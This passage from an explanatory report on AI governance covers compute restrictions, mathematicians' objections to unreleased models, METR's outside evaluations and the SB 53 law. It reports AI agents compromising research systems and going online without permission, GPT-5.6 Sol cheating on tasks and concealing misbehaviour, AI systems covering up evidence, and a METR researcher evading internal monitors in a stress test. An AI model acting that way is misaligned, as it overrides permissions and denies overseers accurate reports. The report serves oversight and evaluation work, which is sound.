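The dispute is also relevant to the proposal to keep the most advanced models internal permanently. Under that proposal, companies would rely more on internal use, and the public would lose the chance to find faults that staff had missed. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models.

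### What the summer's restrictions did to training

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a shared service that its training depended on, then restored it with tight restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

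A narrower restriction had much less effect on the total. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it required staff to run the model only in more secure environments. Astra-class models then lost a further 59.2% of their computing power in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what those models lost, which increased their own allocation by 17.2%.

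OpenAI published only these percentages, but they are enough to work out the effect on the total. Let *A* be the computing power that Astra-class models had before the restriction and *B* the amount that the other models had. The other models' gain was about 85% of Astra's loss, so

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

and *B* comes to about 2.9 times *A*. If Astra-class models had 100 units at the start, the week looked like this:

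| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | about −2.3% |

The general rule is that the total falls by

a × c × (1 − f)

where *a* is the restricted model's share of the total, *c* is the size of the cut to it and *f* is the fraction that moves elsewhere. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. Even if OpenAI had stopped all work on them, the total would have fallen by only about 4%, as long as other models absorbed the same 85%. If none of the chips had found other work, the actual cut would have reduced the total by 15%.

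These figures cover only reinforcement learning during a single week. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, though some researchers told the company they had. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says more bluntly that the computing power "moved rather than stopped".

Whether the restriction failed depends on its purpose. If OpenAI wanted to keep a possibly dangerous model out of insecure systems, it largely succeeded, because Astra-class models lost well over half their computing power until the work could move somewhere safer. If a pause is meant to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up, pausing one model does very little, because researchers use the chips to improve others. Those other models may also be risky. Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI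 has not said which models received the extra computing power.

A pause would slow a whole company only if it covered something all its models need, as the July shutdown of the shared service did, or capped the total computing power used for training. Monitoring also slows research across many models. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored everything at that rate would have to run its models about 17% less.

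## The case that research needs models others can examine

Apollo's argument is about what an internal model might do when something goes wrong. Many mathematicians object to research with unreleased models even when the models work perfectly. They set out their views in three documents between June and September 2026, and asked companies to stop only in the last one.

### What the mathematicians ask of companies

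The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drafted by sixteen researchers and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says that anyone should be able to check a mathematical argument, and that understanding one should in principle require "no proprietary knowledge or equipment". A proof from a secret model can meet that standard if the company publishes the proof in a form people can follow.

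Most of the declaration's recommendations are for mathematicians, funders and governments. The drafters say mathematicians should disclose the tools and computing resources they use, credit earlier work and take full responsibility for correctness. They say governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities. They ask much less of companies, and don't ask any of them to release a model. They note that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. They want joint projects between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as other mathematical work, and to leave employees and contributors free to speak about company policy.

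Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed the letter that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. When a company rushes out a solution without a proper write-up, they say, nobody gains that understanding. The signatories ask only that companies, mathematicians and society address these issues urgently. The letter doesn't mention access to models, and a company could release all its models and still do everything the signatories object to.

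In response, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The group's nine unpaid members include Martin Hairer, who signed the letter, and Timothy Gowers, who did not. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that, apart from confidentiality requirements, the members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public.

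*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), a set of recommendations published on 29 September, opens by refusing to endorse testing advanced problems on models that most scientists can't use. AGMAI writes of the companies that do this, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." It worries about a two-tier system in which companies outrun everyone else and mathematicians lose touch with their own subject, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The models on sale are proprietary too, but AGMAI objects to models other scientists can't use, so a company could presumably comply by waiting to run such tests until it had released the model.

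The other recommendations assume that companies will continue anyway. They draw on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, and AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views are more likely to answer such a survey.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares AGMAI's main requests with that release. Most of the details come from Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

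| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models other scientists can't use | Refused |
| Name the model | Not done |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Not done, and accounts conflict on whether it published any |
| Publish at least a summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | One average for all of them |
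| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | About 42% of main results, with more promised |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempts, with no list of failures |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, while it explores alternatives |
| Keep a record of corrections | Done |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Workshops, conferences and programmes promised |

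OpenAI could easily have named the model and published the prompts. Neither would help a rival build a similar model, so commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving out the name and prompts.

*Slopocalypse*, a blog post on a site run by Columbia University's mathematics department, overstates the case when it claims that OpenAI "completely ignored" the recommendations. It makes a better complaint about AGMAI, whose members were best placed to judge whether OpenAI had followed their advice but left that to "the mathematical community". By contrast, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

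OpenAI plans to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics and other sciences. It argues that AI could eventually give researchers new tools for making discoveries, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. This argument has some merit, because a developer can hardly build a tool for research mathematicians without trying it on research problems, and unsolved problems have no published solutions for the model to have memorised. But a much smaller test would serve that purpose, as the Columbia blogger also points out. Companies can also do useful mathematics with models people already have. Days before OpenAI's release, Meta said that its Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems, using an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has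 Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

The argument also depends on mathematicians having access to the tools. OpenAI is working to release the October model, and its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme offering 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free use of its frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that gives some researchers access to their models, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). At a meeting at the Royal Society in London in late October, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College said that no institution in her native Romania could apply to use the models, and that most countries were in the same position. Hairer added that open models weren't good enough to be an alternative.

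On 26 October OpenAI tried a different approach to publication. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand its new results, and gave up any academic credit for the results. One result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. OpenAI gave the model's 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who kept it private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), another post on the Columbia blog, reports that AGMAI called for its immediate release. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the physicists published the Lean code in November and then, after more complaints, the text of the proof. By OpenAI's account, its models had produced a written proof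 on 9 September.

Checking before publishing is normally good practice, but OpenAI had already publicly announced the result, so the delay mainly stopped other experts from challenging it.

### What a Lean check establishes

To check a proof in Lean, someone has to write the theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

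Readers can accept Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude or Anthropic. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, more than anyone could read, but it could be wrong only if several separate checkers all had unnoticed bugs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Without such a check, errors can get through. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts over a sign error, and thezvi notes that those three came from a group with no Lean proofs.

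But the kernel checks only the theorem as written in the code, so people have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The kernel will accept an easy proof of a trivial fact. AGMAI therefore asks companies for a separate "challenge file" that states the theorem by itself, so that people can examine the statement without reading the proof.

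Two of OpenAI's results had versions of this problem. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem holds either way, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

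The Yang–Mills dispute is over whether OpenAI has solved half of a Millennium problem, which both sides can dispute even if they accept every line of the code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code matched the first half of the problem, though they said they did not fully understand the proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, also on the Columbia blog, quotes a passage in the official problem statement that excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. Edward Witten, who helped write that statement and is a member of AGMAI, nevertheless called the proof a "very important milestone".

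Lean code also contains almost no information about how anyone found the proof. Within hours of the Yang–Mills release, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations, which could recover an argument but not how it was found. A reader of the code can't tell whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its thousandth, or whether a person supplied the decisive idea. Readers know about Alpöge's role in steering the Riemann hypothesis work only because he wrote about it.

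Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, but repeating the discovery is much harder. Another team would need the same model version, prompts, tools and number of attempts, and even then the model might take a different approach and fail. The details AGMAI asks for would let another team try, but only if it had access to the model, no matter how much OpenAI published about the discovery.

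The organisers of First Proof, a test of how well AI handles research mathematics, require companies to provide access and transparency if they want to enter the second round, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. This puts pressure only on companies that want the publicity of taking part.

### Whether a correct proof needs anything more

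A proof's correctness does not depend on what produced it. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, quoted by OpenAI, called the unit distance result "an outstanding achievement" and praised the elegance of its construction. He could judge both from the proof, without using the model.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, extends the argument to understanding in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw. He is probably right that understanding can come after the proof. But the medallists fear that nobody will do the work of interpretation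 once the famous problem is solved, so the money OpenAI has promised for it matters more than it might seem.

The argument is sound for the theorem itself. But companies also use theorems to advertise their models, and a correct proof is weak evidence that a model is generally good at mathematics unless the company also publishes the model's failures. A correct proof also can't show who had an idea first, which Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute.

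*A Modest Proposal*, a Columbia blog post from September, argues that if AI agents are now a method of doing mathematics, mathematicians need to know how the agents worked, including the prompts and the training data. The blogger accepts that repeating the work matters less in mathematics than in experimental science, because people can check the proof. But experimental scientists also describe their methods so that others can use and improve them.

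### When no computer can check the result

Claude tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis before it got its weaker result about the zeros. Because the result is mathematical, those failures don't make it any less certain, though in an experimental science they might.

Suppose a long-running model analyses data from a medical trial in which the drug did nothing. Each way of analysing the data has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. If the model tries *k* independent analyses, the chance that at least one of them seems to work is

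1 − 0.95ᵏ

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at a 5% significance threshold is 5% for one analysis, 64% for 20 independent analyses and 95% for 60. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figures would be lower, but they would still rise with every attempt. A model that keeps trying analyses until one works, and reports only that one, will produce many false findings even if all its calculations are correct. Other scientists therefore need a record of every analysis the model tried. The developer has to save that record separately because the program running the agent may shorten the model's own text during a long run.

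They may also need to know how often the model's suggestions succeed. OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) lists choosing the most promising experiments among the things AI can help with. Say a model proposes chemical compounds, a share π of which really work, and a laboratory test detects 80% of the good ones but also wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. The chance that a compound works, given that it passed, is

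0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

A compound that passes its laboratory test has a 94% chance of working if half of the model's proposals are good, but only a 14% chance if one in a hundred is. The test result is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires the model's track record, and the developer may be the only one who has it.

Another laboratory can make up for much of this ignorance by repeating the test, which requires only the compound and the test procedure. If the compound passes a second, independent test, the 14% rises to 72%. How much others must know about the model therefore depends partly on how expensive the experiment is to repeat. They need to know very little for a cheap chemical test, but before starting a drug trial that takes years, they would want the model's full record of proposals and failures.

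Access to the model matters most when researchers use it to take measurements. If a model sorts 50,000 microscope images into healthy and diseased cells, the finding depends on how accurately the model sorts them. To check the finding, other scientists would need the images, the model's error rate on images that experts had already labelled, and a way to run the same version again. A developer that replaces its models every few weeks would have to keep the old version. If it won't, scientists can sort a sample of the images by hand or with another model. If the results agree, the finding no longer depends only on a model they can't use.

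Scientists sometimes rely on an instrument that only one institution has. Only CERN has a Large Hadron Collider, yet physicists accept its results, partly because separate teams with separate detectors can check each other's findings. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, compared AI models to the collider at the Royal Society meeting. At CERN, a research board advised by scientific committees decides who gets access, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves who can use their best models.

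## Whether outsiders can check a model the public cannot use

OpenAI and Anthropic let a few outsiders examine models that the public can't use. What they can establish depends on how much the company lets them see.

### A ladder of access

| Access | What an outside evaluator can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs | Whether a proof or a program is correct | How often the model failed, and what it did along the way |
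| Use of the model | How well it does on tasks the evaluator chose | Why it succeeded, and whether it acts the same when nobody is testing it |
| Raw reasoning | Whether a success was honest, and whether the model had noticed the test | Any thinking the model did not write down |
| A version without safeguards | How much harm the model could do if it never refused | How well the safeguards work in ordinary use |
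| Facts about training | Whether training rewarded cheating, or taught the model to make its reasoning look harmless | Whatever the company leaves out or has not noticed |
| Work inside the company | How staff really use the model, and whether the monitors catch misbehaviour | Anything the company puts off limits |

METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. With an unreleased model, an evaluator needs the developer's permission for everything below the first row of the table.

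Long runs make testing much harder, because an evaluator can't afford many of them. Suppose an evaluator watches *n* independent runs and sees no misbehaviour. At 95% confidence, the highest rate of misbehaviour that still fits this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 20 clean runs, the model could still be misbehaving in as many as about 14% of runs. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs. That is affordable if each run lasts ten minutes, but if each lasts a week, it takes nearly six years of agent time, all of which the evaluator must pay for even if the runs happen in parallel. The Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars, so nobody is going to repeat it 299 times.

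But the developer's staff may already have done thousands of long runs. An evaluator who can read the records of those runs gets a large sample of the model's behavior on real tasks at almost no cost. For long-running models, these records are probably more useful than all the tests an evaluator could pay for.

The records are enormous, though. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would take one person more than 3,000 years to read full-time. An evaluator would need another model to do most of the reading, and would have to be sure the agents hadn't tampered with the record. METR's *Updates* says that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect the tools that record what agents do as they would critical security systems.

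### The pilot at four companies

Most outside testing covers a single model shortly before its release, so it misses models a company never releases. METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals instead. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

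METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes what went into each:

- For means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.
- For motive, it collected incidents from public reports, from the companies' private accounts and from its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclinations directly.
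- For opportunity, it relied on what the companies disclosed about their monitoring and on an experiment in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating without anyone's knowledge or permission, but only on a small scale, and that a determined company could have shut them down.

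The researcher's notes correspond to a model's raw reasoning, so the result is reassuring only if models have to write their reasoning down. In the pilot, METR could establish that they did because it had information about the models' architectures, which made long chains of reasoning impossible without written text. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that model architecture is off limits under METR's October agreement with Anthropic. If the restriction covers the facts METR relied on in the pilot, METR will have to take Anthropic's word that future models need to write their reasoning down. This matters more now than it did in March because GPT-6 Astra can do some work without writing any reasoning.

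METR was open about the pilot's limits. A company could leave at any time before it had approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so it left out some interesting supporting details without a note. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and a reader commenting on its post wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

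The most serious of these limits is that a company could leave without readers knowing. Readers know that four companies finished but can't tell whether a fifth started and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. Dropping weak claims is less of a problem, since any careful evaluator does that. It would bias the report only if METR held claims that flattered the companies to a lower standard.

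The companies did give up the important power to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, but only as notice. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by 5 December it had not published a second report on the four companies. METR lists only one later exercise of this kind, which ran from August to October and covered Anthropic alone.

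### GPT-5.6 Sol: deep access and no firm measurement

In June, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting the model up in Codex, and updated answers to some of the questions from the pilot (METR, 2026). METR still couldn't say how long a task the model could do.

The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

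| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time human work because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, of which METR already had few. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours or more. Raw reasoning can help an evaluator identify when a model succeeded by cheating, but the evaluator can't tell from it whether the model would have managed the task honestly.

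METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. An outsider who wants to check that conclusion has to trust OpenAI's scores as well as METR's judgement.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had reported internal incidents to METR, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. A cleaner record in a later model could worry METR more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection instead of behaving better. A test before release can't show which happened, and METR thinks that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

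OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and understood that the teams were checking only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What eleven weeks at Anthropic added

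METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn from internal data. In August, Anthropic's public risk report estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, with a central value just below two and a speed-up above two described as plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

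The difference mattered because Anthropic's early warning threshold was a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A reader of only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

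Data on unreleased models also changed the apparent trend in AI progress. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone fit steady progress with one jump at Mythos. Including the internal models shows progress speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

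An evaluator who relied on interviews alone would have formed a very different impression, because staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole had sped up less than that, and without the test scores the evaluator would have had trouble telling how much less.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose this, and the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

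Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but Anthropic could still show it to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules.

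Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers had meanwhile become more generous. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations. Under a separate arrangement from the 11-week study, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

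Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors, who get their powers from the law.

In May, METR (2026) nevertheless found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models. It relies on donations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, which makes it easier to publish such findings.

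### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator working inside a company learns a lot from talking to its staff. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about what part, if any, talking to METR played in the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was actually fired for his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

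Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

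OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that but did not explain how.

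In both accounts, communication with an outside safety group could have played a part. The accounts differ on whether the researchers broke a rule and whether OpenAI used that rule as a pretext. Outsiders can't settle either question without the specific allegations, which Balesni has invited OpenAI to put in writing.

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff use codenames for unreleased models. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys earlier this year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

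But OpenAI's dismissals could damage outside inspection even if all three were justified. Employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably say less to the next evaluator. A company could avoid much of this problem by writing down what staff may tell evaluators. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

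The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. On 22 October, METR published a study in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The study is evidence against a complete break between OpenAI and METR, though the testing may predate the dismissals.

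### Other ways to check

Government institutes can test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview while the public couldn't use it, and helped test the safeguards on Fable 5. The institute can draw on public money and classified information, which METR can't. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, described in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, summarised two years of research. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60%, and its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Outsiders can use such findings to follow the whole field, but learn much less from them about how one company uses one unreleased model.

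Internal auditors look further into a company, examining its controls and reporting to its board. Banks and listed companies already have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's decision-making. Audits of the model are the most direct but go out of date fastest, while those of decision-making stay current longest, which helps when a company begins training a better model six days before it releases the last one. Auditors examining decision-making could have asked who at OpenAI had the authority to let the Hugging Face test continue after the alert on 27 June.

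Internal auditors can see confidential information with less risk of a leak, but they are less independent than outsiders. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them sees. This would help a board that wants to know the truth, but the public would learn nothing unless the company published the findings.

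Employees who report concerns already know where the problems are. But they risk their jobs, and if they stay anonymous, as the sources for the November story about keeping models internal did, readers have trouble judging their claims. Even a good written policy may not protect them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta.

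That index is the broadest but shallowest of these checks. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 were about whistleblowing policies and only 3 were about internal use.

The index's treatment of OpenAI shows how little a survey can detect. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's work with outside testers. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI team had already seen agents going online without permission, but the panel had no way to know that. The panel did give OpenAI good advice, to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, but it based this on reading the company's policies.

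### What would settle whether voluntary inspection is enough

Supporters of voluntary inspection can point to how quickly it has improved. In June OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions, and by October Anthropic had given up any veto. Critics can answer that a company still chooses its evaluator, decides what to redact and could end the arrangement.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. AI evaluators have to rely largely on judgement because they have no settled equivalent of the rules accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra argues that the field can't develop standards while the evidence stays private. If she is right, a legal duty to admit inspectors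 wouldn't solve this part of the problem either.

Companies and their evaluators could still help decide the dispute by publishing what the evaluators had known, and when, whenever a serious incident becomes public. METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, about a month after OpenAI's staff first saw agents going online and a day before the alert that the staff let pass. OpenAI had told METR about some internal incidents, but METR described them only in general terms, so readers can't tell whether the one in May was among them. If evaluators usually knew about such incidents, the remaining problem is their freedom to warn people. Otherwise, they need more access, which voluntary agreements have failed to provide.

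A second evaluator could also review the evidence that Anthropic redacted, before seeing METR's conclusions. If it too attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, the public would have much better reason to believe a figure it can't check. A very different estimate would show that the result depends heavily on who reviews the evidence.

The four companies in METR's pilot have the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Critics would expect this pattern if careful companies volunteer for outside testing and careless ones stay away, though taking part may itself have raised some grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have since signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, UA.News reports, so xAI will be an early test of whether a voluntary promise can get a company with a poor record to accept outside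 testing.

There may also be too few inspectors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Inspections required by law would face the same shortage.

A finding that seriously harmed the company would be the best test of an outside review. METR's November report came out just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic let the report's conclusions stand. But this was a fairly easy test, because investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as a year ago. A harder test would be an evaluator concluding, days before a launch, that staff should stop using the company's best model.

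## What developers must report about internal models, and what more they could disclose

METR can inspect an internal model only while the company agrees to it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union impose duties that companies can't opt out of, and all three cover at least some models that never reach the market. But these laws mostly require a company to describe its own risks to a government office in confidence, so the public learns very little about any particular model.

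To compare them, suppose Quillmoor, the imaginary company with the battery model, has annual revenue above $500 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. From 1 February to 31 May 2027, staff in California, New York and Germany use it for research. On 10 March they discover that the model has bypassed a restriction and sent unpublished results to an outside laboratory. They pause it for two weeks, fix the fault and resume using it. Nobody is hurt, and Quillmoor later retires the model without releasing it.

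### California's SB 53

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The developer must then publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. Internal use doesn't trigger this duty, and neither does giving METR access to evaluate the model. Limited access for other purposes apparently does, so the law seems to have required a public report on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's Glasswing partners used for their own work but ordinary customers couldn't buy.

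Large developers have two regular duties that do cover internal use:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, how they review safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how they protect unreleased weights.
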